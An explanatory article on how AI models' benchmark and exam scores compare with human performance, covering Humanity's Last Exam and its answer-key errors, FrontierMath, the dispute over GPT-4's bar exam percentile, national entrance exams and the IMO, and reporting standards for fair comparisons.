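The leading systems' scores have since approached the maximum. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists the companies' own figures as of December 2025, which ranged from 87% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 93.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 198 questions, the difference between 93.8% and 96% is four or five answers. The standard error at 96% is about 1.4 percentage points, so one run of each model is not enough to show which of the two is better.

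### Humanity's Last Exam

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, now directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. In 2024 the center and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, invited specialists around the world to submit the hardest questions they could think of. The resulting benchmark came out in January 2025, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was built.

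The public set has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the set, and the rest covers more than a hundred subjects, including classics and engineering. About 14% of the questions include an image. Roughly a quarter are multiple choice, and the others need a short answer, such as a number or a name, which a second language model checks against the answer key. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in the tail of hummingbirds supports. The organizers keep another set private to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public one.

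Several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, tried each question before a reviewer saw it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the organizers allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve their questions, and in a second round organizers and reviewers chose which to accept.

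The reviewers did not have to fully verify a contributor's solution if that would take more than five minutes, and could concentrate instead on whether the question met the guidelines. That is understandable with 13,000 questions, some of which only a handful of people could solve, but it means that many answers were accepted mainly on their contributors' word.

Phan and colleagues report no measured human score for Humanity's Last Exam, so there is no human score to support a claim that a model is "above human experts" on it. Getting one would be difficult, because each of the hundred-odd subjects would need its own specialists. GPQA has measured scores for both experts and non-experts, while MMLU has a measured score only for crowd workers.

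The first scores were very low, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%. Phan and colleagues state that this is partly by design, since questions were accepted only if such models failed to answer them correctly.

### What filtering does to a score

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that contributors submit 1,000 short-answer questions and a single model filters them. The model always gets 400 right, gets each of another 300 right half the time, and always gets the last 300 wrong. Its average score on all 1,000 would be 55%.

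The filter removes the 400 easy questions and, in a typical run, half of the uncertain ones. That leaves 450 questions: 150 that the model happened to get wrong on that run and 300 that it cannot answer. The model scores 0% on these because the filter removed every question it got right. If someone runs the same model again, it will get about half of the 150 right, for a score of 75 out of 450, or 17%. The score rises even though the model hasn't improved, because the filter kept the uncertain questions on which it had been unlucky.

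Multiple-choice questions make this worse. A model that guesses at random on 1,000 questions with four options will get about 750 wrong. If it answers those 750 again, it will score about 25%. Using several models as the filter reduces the effect, because a question is kept only if every model gets it wrong.

This kind of recovery probably explains little of the later rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The first published scores came from fresh runs, so they already include the recovery of the models used in the filter, which was at most 8 points. A model outside the filter could gain more, because it may be able to answer some questions that the filtering models could not. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model outside the filter, scored only 8.5% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not a strong sign of progress, but chance recovery can't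 explain most of a rise from 8% to over 50%.

In about four out of five attempts, the models did too well for the question to pass the filter. A model that scored 8% on the final set could therefore have answered a large share of the questions that specialists first considered very hard. The 8% showed how the model did on the questions that remained, but was much weaker evidence of the general gap between models and specialists.

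GPQA Diamond selected its questions in a similar way, but based on people's answers. It kept only questions that most non-experts had missed, so their score of about 22%, which is below chance, was bound to be low. Their 34% on all the collected questions is the fairer figure.

### Errors in the answer keys

All these scores depend on the answer key being correct. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, but the rate varied widely by subject. In virology, they found problems in 57% of the questions they checked. The listed answer was wrong in 33% of those checked, and other questions were unclear or had more than one correct option.

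Wrong keys limit what even a perfect solver can score. Let e be the fraction of faulty questions and g the chance that the correct response to a faulty question happens to match the key. A perfect solver then scores

S = (1 − e) + e × g.

A perfect solver gets no credit when a multiple-choice question has one correct option and the key lists another. When two options are equally correct and the key lists only one, it gets credit half the time on average. If 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty and all of them have wrong keys, a perfect solver scores 93.5%. With a realistic mixture of faults, it scores slightly more. Models that score a little over 90% are therefore quite close to the limit, and differences of a point or two between them may depend on how they respond to faulty questions. A model that scored 98% would have matched many of the key's wrong answers, which would suggest that it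 had been exposed to the key.

#### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Filtering questions against models tends to concentrate such errors. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as having failed, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam had wrong keys and that no model matched them. All 2,100 would pass, making up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The 3% is invented, and many attempts were probably new versions of the same question, but an ordinary error rate among contributors could still become a high one in the benchmark unless the reviewers caught the mistakes.

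*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI tools for biology, checked the official answers to the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in July 2025. It compared them with published research, using independent specialists and an AI program that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how the question was interpreted. Ríos, too, attributes the errors to the rule that the leading models had to get the questions wrong.

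One of FutureHouse's examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, which lasted a tiny fraction of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid at room temperature and that nobody would count it as part of the Earth's matter. Models get the question wrong, but it is unclear what knowledge it tests.

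Phan and colleagues disputed the size of the problem. They estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of questions in the full public set. After FutureHouse's audit, they had several reviewers examine a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argue that a single specialist may easily miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and that some questions require knowledge from laboratory experience that a literature search won't find.

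This is a reasonable argument for using several reviewers, and it probably explains some of the gap, but 18% is still high. A perfect solver would score only 82% on those questions if it never matched a faulty key. Readers who assume that 100% is achievable will underestimate how much of the benchmark the best models have already solved.

#### Corrected versions

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse released "HLE Bio/Chem Gold", a smaller set of checked questions. HLE's organizers started HLE-Rolling, which they update as people report errors and contribute new questions. In September 2026 they added HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions.

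The most extensive outside revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several leading models also made eight attempts at each question, mainly to reveal cases where they disagreed sharply with the answer key. Specialists at Alibaba then made the decision, and accepted only 668 questions unchanged.

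When a question looked repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction that kept its original purpose, and a final reviewer chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because specialists disagreed or the answer depended on assumptions or expertise the team did not have. A revised question did not necessarily have a wrong answer, since the project's 19 types of defect include bad notation and flaws in the worked solution.

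Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark. On the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up about a quarter of the set, which is within the range the earlier audits found.

This procedure carries some risk of circularity, because a specialist who sees several strong models agree on a different answer may be more willing to change the key, and each such change raises the models' scores. Alibaba also develops its own language models. However, people made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues released a record of the changes, so others can check them. Until someone does, the size of the gain is less certain than the fact that the original key had many errors.

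### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam since 2025

Published scores for this benchmark come from several versions of it and from different test conditions, and they aren't directly comparable.

| Date | Model | Score | Questions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Full set, tested by the organizers |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | Google's figure, without tools |
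| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8% | Google's figure, with web search and code |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0% | Google's figure, without tools |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53.3% | Run by Artificial Analysis |
| September 2026 | Best listed model | 61.4% | Questions without images only |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% | HLE-Diamond, 1,000 refined questions |

Tools made a difference of about eight points for Gemini 3 Pro. A model with web access can look up the obscure facts that some questions need, and it may also find the questions online. The video-call company Zoom, which builds AI agents that use tools, keeps a separate ranking for runs with tools. Its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that Scale AI's official ranking focuses on models without tools, and that people often mix scores for the full set with those for the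 text-only part.

That second mistake can easily change a score by a few points. If a model gets 61.4% of the text questions right and, say, 40% of those with images, its score on the full set is about 58%.

The June figure comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* reports that when Fable 5's safety filters for topics such as biology and chemistry are triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. So the 53.3% is the score of the two models together. The run cost about $2,200, more than for any other model the company had tested. A month later Claude Opus 5 also scored 53%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

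The organizers estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. If that share of the answer keys is wrong and the model never matches a wrong key, then a score of 53.3% means it correctly answered 63% (0.533 / 0.846) of the questions with correct keys.

In the most recent result, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on HLE-Diamond with 80.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2%. By the same calculation, 80.2% would correspond to about 68% on the original set if the Diamond questions are all sound and as hard as the other sound ones. So the rise from 61.4% may come partly from better questions and partly from a better model. Separating the two would require running one model on both sets, and the selection of questions may also have changed the difficulty.

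### FrontierMath

FrontierMath went through the same cycle of low first scores, errors and correction, but faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote several hundred unpublished problems, and other mathematicians reviewed them. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check, and is usually too complicated to guess. The first three tiers run from hard undergraduate problems to early research level. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 problems meant to be harder. OpenAI paid for much of the work and had access to most of the original problems and solutions, so other companies' scores are somewhat more reliable evidence than its own.

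In 2025 Epoch established a partial human baseline by giving 23 of the benchmark's problems to eight teams, about forty mathematicians and students in all. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19%, and all the teams together solved about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a fairly small model, solved 22%. Some of the problems could take a specialist days, so the human figures only show what people can do within the time limit. Tier 4 has no comparable human figure.

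When FrontierMath came out, leading models solved under 2% of its problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when that tier launched. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Tier 4 now has 43 problems.

An error rate of 42% is striking for a benchmark that professional mathematicians wrote and reviewed. If all of those errors had made the expected answer wrong, a perfect solver could have scored only 58% on the first version. The real limit was presumably higher, because a good solver can still reach the intended answer from an unclear problem statement. But no one could tell from the scores alone whether a model had failed at the mathematics or had solved the problem and been marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

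Models improved greatly around the same time. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the corrected Tier 4, while Opus 4.5 had scored under 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. The correction can explain only a small part of this difference. Even if the highest possible score on the old version was 58%, a score of 10% on it would correspond to about 17% on an error-free set. These runs used Epoch's standard setup, which lets the model run Python code, so they count as results with tools.

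In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. It then solved the only problem in the tier that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after releasing it.

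## Language models sitting exams written for people

Exams written for people have thousands of candidates, and the examiners often publish the distribution of scores, so a tester can work out what share of the candidates a model beat. Few people have taken FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, so it is hard to compare a model's score on them with a person's.

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, on the multiple-choice half of the US bar exam. Law graduates in most states must pass the exam before they can practice. With the best prompts and settings they tried, the model got 50.3% right, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student. Bommarito and Katz expected a language model to pass this half of the exam in the near future. Less than three months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed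 the whole exam.

### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists results for more than thirty exams, contests and sets of practice questions, most with a percentile. OpenAI withheld the model's size and nearly everything about its training, so the exam results were a large part of the evidence outsiders had about it. News outlets repeated the bar exam figure widely, and other researchers soon gave the model exams from their own fields. In *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, for example, GPT-4 got 85% of the questions right across three sittings of the written German medical licensing exam, while students averaged 76%.

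#### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the most recent official exams that were public, or on practice exams from study books it had bought. For most multiple-choice sections, it adjusted its prompts and settings on one exam, then ran GPT-4 once on another for the final score. The prompt contained several solved questions from a similar exam, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation before it chose an answer. If a multiple-choice question had a diagram, the model received the image. For written questions, OpenAI's staff described the diagrams in words.

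GPT-4 answered each written question once. One or two contractors experienced in grading that kind of essay marked the answers in subjects like English and history, and OpenAI marked the more technical answers itself using the official scoring guides. It combined the multiple-choice and written scores with publicly available formulas, some from exam-preparation websites, and looked up the percentile for each total in published score distributions. It also checked how many of the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data.

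The bar exam was an exception, because OpenAI's collaborators at Stanford and at Casetext, a legal AI company, ran it.

#### An uneven profile

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 169 out of 170 | about 99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 out of 400 | about 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 out of 180 | about 88th |
| AP Biology | 5 out of 5 | 85th to 100th |
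| GRE Quantitative | 163 out of 170 | about 80th |
| GRE Writing | 4 out of 6 | about 54th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 out of 5 | 43rd to 59th |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest, up to tenth grade) | 30 out of 150 | 6th to 12th |
| Codeforces (online programming contests) | rating of 392 | below 5th |

A person who scores at the 99th percentile on GRE Verbal is unlikely to score below the 25th on a high school literature exam. GPT-4's scores varied much more from exam to exam than a typical candidate's, so nobody could have predicted one from another the way an admissions officer might for a student.

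Some of the variation comes from differences in who takes each exam. AP exams have only five possible scores, so each score covers a range of percentiles. A 4 covers the 71st to 88th percentiles in chemistry but the 43rd to 59th in Calculus BC, which attracts strong students. Pupils who enter a mathematics contest are an even more select group.

GPT-4 did poorly on the AMC 10, though, scoring 30 points. The contest has 25 questions with five options each, and awards six points for a correct answer and 1.5 for a blank. Random guessing also scores 30 on average, and an empty paper would score 37.5. GPT-4 scored 60 on the AMC 12, a harder contest for older pupils. The difference between the two scores is only five correct answers, and one run on 25 questions is a very noisy measurement, so the higher score on the harder contest may be due to chance.

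GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 is an average of very different results. OpenAI took ten recent contests, gave the model ten attempts at each problem, and simulated the rating it would settle at if it kept repeating the same performance. In about half of the simulations, GPT-4 solved nothing and got a rating of 0. Its best single contest gave a rating of around 1,300.

GPT-4 scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on the exams that test writing most directly. Both models scored 4 in GRE Writing and 2 in AP English Literature. But on the bar exam, where half of the marks are for written answers, OpenAI reported a rise from about the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5 to about the 90th for GPT-4.

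### The bar exam and the 90th percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam, which most states use, takes twelve hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from a 200-question multiple-choice test, and the rest come from six essays and two longer tasks in which the candidate drafts a document, such as a legal memo, from supplied materials. Most states that use the exam require 270 points to pass.

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test behind OpenAI's figure. The test combined a full-length practice exam of official multiple-choice questions with the written questions from July 2022. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right. It beat the average student in five of the seven subjects and scored below average in constitutional law and torts (the law of injuries and other civil wrongs). It averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written answers.

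The organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the 90th-percentile figure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found the likely origin in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, where a footnote mentions a percentile chart from a recent exam. The chart came from the Illinois bar exam of February 2019. Illinois had not yet adopted the Uniform Bar Exam, but its exam was similar enough to allow an approximate conversion.

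#### One score and four reference populations

Most law graduates take the bar exam in July, soon after finishing law school, and many who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower than first-time candidates. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July, so GPT-4's 298 was near the top of an unusually weak group.

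| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Even the July group includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of candidates nationally. No one has published the score distribution for first-time candidates alone, so Martínez estimated it by assuming a normal curve. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and because the examiners scale the written half to match, their average total should be about 287.6.

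He worked out the spread of scores from the pass rate in New York. If x is the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the point on a standard normal curve below which the failing share of candidates lies, the standard deviation is

σ = (x − μ) / z.

In his results, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, which corresponds to a z of about −0.50. The standard deviation is then (270 − 287.6) / (−0.50), or about 35 points. GPT-4's score is 10.4 points above the mean, which is 0.30 standard deviations. Writing Φ for the share of a normal distribution below a given point, its percentile among first-time candidates is

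Φ(0.30) = 0.62.

To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, one removes the 31% below 270 and asks what share of the rest it beat:

(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.45.

Martínez's abstract gives this last figure as about the 48th percentile, which in his more detailed table belongs to a score of 300.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. First-time candidates are the natural group for testing whether GPT-4 would have beaten most people trying to become lawyers, and its place at the 62nd percentile among them modestly supports that claim. A comparison with new lawyers should include only candidates who passed, and GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of that group. Even so, a bar exam percentile is a weak measure of legal skill, because candidates gain nothing from scoring above the pass mark. Martínez contrasts this with the LSAT, where law school applicants have a reason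 to score as high as they can.

The 15th percentile for the written part is probably too low. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half the usual pass mark. Some candidates pass with weaker essays because they do well on the multiple-choice questions, and including them would raise GPT-4's rank. He concedes it is implausible that everyone who passes scores at least 135 on the written part, but expects the errors in the two halves of the exam to balance out.

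#### Did GPT-4 really score 298?

Martínez then checked the score itself by running the multiple-choice exam 50 times, with two prompts and five temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output). GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure, and neither the temperature nor the choice between the two prompts made a significant difference.

Larger differences between prompts did affect GPT-4's score. With a bare instruction to answer the question, it got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and several solved examples, it got 79.5%. On the exam's scale, these are about 150 and 164 points out of 200. Adding the reported written score of 140 gives totals of 290 and 304, so changing the prompt alone could move GPT-4 from the 53rd to the 68th percentile of first-time candidates.

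The choice of questions matters about as much. Martínez's 95% interval for the replication is narrow, from 74.7% to 76.4%, but it comes from repeating the same 200 questions, so it measures only how much GPT-4's score varies between runs. For a new set of 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which makes the 95% interval about 6 percentage points either way. Each percentage point is worth roughly 1.6 points on the exam's scale in this range, so different questions could have raised or lowered the total by about ten points, enough to put GPT-4 anywhere between the 50th and 72nd percentiles of first-time candidates.

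His objections to the written score are more serious. Official graders follow a detailed guide for each question, whereas Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland. Successful candidates wrote those samples, but only the state board knows what marks they received. Official graders are also trained, and practice on a shared set of 30 essays until they mark consistently. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's answers had co-written the paper, reported no such training, and did not grade blind at first. They later gave blinded samples to other lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own.

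None of this casts much doubt on the pass, since the written score would have to be 28 points too high for GPT-4 to fall below 270. The percentile is much more sensitive to errors in that score. If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4's written answers would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates.

#### The original authors' reply

Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that when the first version of Martínez's paper came out, Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's highest essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. They also promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper.

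Their point about the essays is relevant to whether 298 is too high or too low, but neither argument addresses the main objection, that most of the February candidates had already failed once. The pandemic doesn't help choose between the two Illinois charts either, since the July chart Martínez used dates from 2018. The abstract of the final version gives GPT-4's score and compares it with the pass mark, but doesn't include a percentile.

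OpenAI's account of the improvement over GPT-3.5 is better supported. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, below the 10th percentile that OpenAI reported. By his estimates, GPT-4 still scored 60 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released only a few months earlier.

### A written exam with official graders

A Polish experiment avoided the grading problem by having the real examiners mark the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the 2025 exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The human candidates were qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience in the field. The government office that supports the Chamber started the project to find out whether language models could help the Chamber's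 adjudicators.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. They had the same time limits as the candidates but also had a search system, which the candidates did not, that retrieved laws and earlier rulings. The exam was new, so the models could not have seen the questions in training.

The knowledge test had 50 questions with three options each. GPT-4.1 got about 74% right and Bielik 70%. Claude got 40%, mainly because Anthropic's limits on how fast a customer can send requests left it time for only 30 questions. It got 20 of those right.

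In the written part, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a fictional case, and need 50 of 100 points to pass. The official committee gave 37 points to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude and 8 to Bielik. It gave all three zero points for their choice and use of legal provisions, and Claude had cited articles that do not exist. The committee also found errors that would have disqualified all three models even with a higher total.

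Karp and colleagues also asked language models to grade the answers, and the models' marks often differed from the committee's. A generous automatic grader could have turned these failures into passes, which is a concern for any exam result graded by another model.

The result is poor evidence about what current models can do, because the three models were not the strongest available even in 2025 and much better ones have come out since. But it suggests that Martínez was right to worry about the bar exam essays, since legal writing that looks competent may score poorly when trained examiners check every citation.

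### National entrance exams from 2024 to 2026

#### The universities of Tokyo and Kyoto

The University of Tokyo's entrance exam, which the Todai Robot team gave up on in 2016, has become a yearly test for commercial language models. LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, gave it to GPT-4 in 2024, and the model failed every version. In 2025 OpenAI's o1 reached the pass mark for the first time.

A year later, GPT-5.2 Thinking outscored every successful applicant to the University of Tokyo, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores*. It scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam, where the best applicant to the most competitive medical track scored 453, and 452 on the humanities exam, where the best applicant scored 434. It also beat the top scorers in law and medicine at Kyoto University. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U.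 of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that LifePrompt used both the national Common Test and the University of Tokyo's own papers.

If a model scores higher than the best applicant, it also scores higher than everyone in any subgroup of applicants, so this comparison, unlike the one for the bar exam, doesn't depend on which applicants are counted.

LifePrompt has an interest in impressive results, and its head used this one to urge companies to adopt AI. But the graders were teachers at Kawai Juku, a large chain of exam-preparation schools, and had long experience with these exams. The exams were also new to the model, since OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and students sat the papers in early 2026.

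LifePrompt gave the model the questions as images, much as a student would see them, but The Straits Times doesn't report a time limit or whether the model could search the web. By the time the company announced the results in late April, anyone with web access could have looked for published solutions. The model's strong performance in January is somewhat reassuring. IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) reports that it scored 97% on 15 subjects of the Common Test, with full marks in nine, within days of the exam.

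Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that LifePrompt also tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and that the OpenAI and Google models beat the best human score on the medical track. Since two of the three models did so, the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

GPT-5.2 got full marks in mathematics and 90% in English, but only 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history. A student with 25% on the history essays would normally struggle to get into the humanities program, but the model came first because it lost so few points elsewhere. The Todai Robot had roughly the opposite profile, strong in history and weak in English, although its history questions were multiple choice.

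#### The gaokao

The Yangcheng Evening News, a newspaper in Guangzhou, gave eight Chinese and American models the 2026 gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and published the results in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied for first in the science track with 708 points out of 750, high enough to be among the top scores that Guangdong province does not publish. Only Spark X2 scored above 700 in the history track.

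The newspaper's procedure was better than most. Every model got the same prompt and one attempt, with no follow-up questions and no editing. Two experienced teachers independently graded the essays and worked solutions, without knowing which model had written them. The testers used each company's best web version with the longest thinking setting. But they had no official copy of the questions, so they pieced them together from several versions circulating online. They used another province's geography paper because they could not get Guangdong's.

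The questions were a few weeks old, so they were almost certainly too recent to be in the models' training data. But the newspaper had found them online, and it does not report whether the testers had turned off web search.

The teachers' comments show that exam marks depend on more than a correct answer. Spark X2 got 15 out of 17 points on one of the hardest mathematics problems, losing two for using a symbol from university mathematics. Other models reached the right answer with methods outside the school syllabus, which can also lose points. A high school teacher could reasonably mark these choices down even if a mathematician might not consider them errors. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max wrote the best Chinese essay, which scored 57 out of 60, with one of the three lost points deducted for length.

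The essay marks ranged from 53 to 57, far above GPT-5.2's 25% on the history essays in Tokyo. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The Chinese essay requires a well-organized argument on a broad theme, and one complaint about the lowest-scoring essay was that its examples were too ordinary. A history essay usually needs specific facts and causes, so fluent writing helps less. Claims that language models are good or bad at essays are therefore too broad to be useful.

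#### The Korean CSAT

South Korean students took the College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT) on November 19, 2026. The next day, Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, reported how three AI tools did in a test by The Korea Times. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, answered all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions correctly. The free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, got 71 of the 74 right. The free version of ChatGPT got full marks in English but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics.

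The newspaper could check the answers against the official key, so no one had to grade essays. Opus 5.5 had come out in September, so it could not have learned the questions in training. Jung does not claim the conditions were equal and warns against reading the results as a ranking. The tools ran with different settings, and the "less than five minutes" reported for Claude is the model's own estimate. Claude also wrote and ran Python code to check two probability questions by listing every possible combination, which students cannot do during the exam.

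ChatGPT's low mathematics score is hard to interpret because the tool gave only two wrong answers and marked the other twelve as unconfirmed. Perplexity skipped two questions because it could not read a chart and a graph in the PDF files. The formulas came through to Claude as garbled text, so it converted the pages to images and read those. At least some of the differences between the tools may therefore be due to how well they handle documents rather than how well they do mathematics.

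The 74 questions also differ from the exam any student takes. The mathematics questions cover all three electives, of which a student chooses one, and the English section leaves out listening. A perfect result shows Claude would have got full marks in mathematics with any elective, but it does not give a complete English score.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. Its six problems are new each year and require full proofs, which the contest's experts grade. Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours, without books or calculators.

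In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 out of 42 on International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, one point short of a gold medal. Mathematicians with IMO experience graded the solutions. However, people had first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The result was impressive, but a human contestant with the same score would have earned it under much harder conditions.

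The 2025 results followed the contest's rules much more closely. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both models read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs within the time limit. The IMO's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI asked three former medalists to mark its own. OpenAI said its model had no internet access or other tools.

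The organizers confirmed Google's score but added that they could not verify how much computation the companies had used or whether people had helped. Without knowing the amount of computation, it is hard to interpret the time limit. Google's model explored several approaches in parallel, which a human contestant cannot do, so it may have fit far more than four and a half hours of work into the four and a half hours allowed.

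### What a fair comparison has to report

Several groups have published guidance on comparing people with AI systems. The most concrete is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts. They designed it for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but expect much of it to apply in other fields. They wrote it partly because companies sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without defining which humans they mean.

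Under the standard, a report with a human baseline should state who the people were, how the testers recruited them, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. It should also describe how the testers got people to do their best, including the time, resources and incentives they had. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The bar exam dispute shows how much the choice of people can matter, since the same score of 298 was at the 90th percentile of one group and the 45th of another.

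*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving people and machines matching trials and designing the test to account for the differences between them. Most tests of language models on human exams don't use matching trials. For example, GPT-4 read descriptions of diagrams that candidates had to interpret themselves, and Claude answered Korean electives that no student takes together.

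Unequal conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* draws on a distinction between performance, what a test records, and competence, the underlying ability. The way testers administer a task can lower performance without any lack of competence. For example, a limit on requests determined how many questions Claude could answer on the Polish knowledge test, where it scored 40%. Readers who see only the percentage will take it as a measure of legal knowledge.

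McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state the model's exact version, the prompting method, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. If people graded the answers, the report should also say who they were and how well they agreed. The number of runs matters because a tester can make many attempts and publish only the best. Bommarito and Katz ran GPT-3.5 through 107 sample exams. Their 50.3% came from the best combination of prompt and settings, while the averages in their tables were between 42% and 46%. They disclosed this, but comparing 50.3% with the students' 68% still sets the model's best result against an average one.

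Testers cannot remove some differences between models and human candidates, so they can only describe them. Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively takes a closed-book exam with the book open, because it has absorbed so much text in training. One could reply that candidates also spend years studying law, and that both have to answer from memory. But the models that took the Polish exam did have the statutes available, and the examiners thought a person with the same access would have answered every question on the knowledge test correctly. By that standard GPT-4.1's 74% was disappointing, although it might have been a good score for a candidate working from memory. Testers who can run a model both with and without reference material should publish both scores and say which condition the human candidates had.

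## Experiments with new and altered questions

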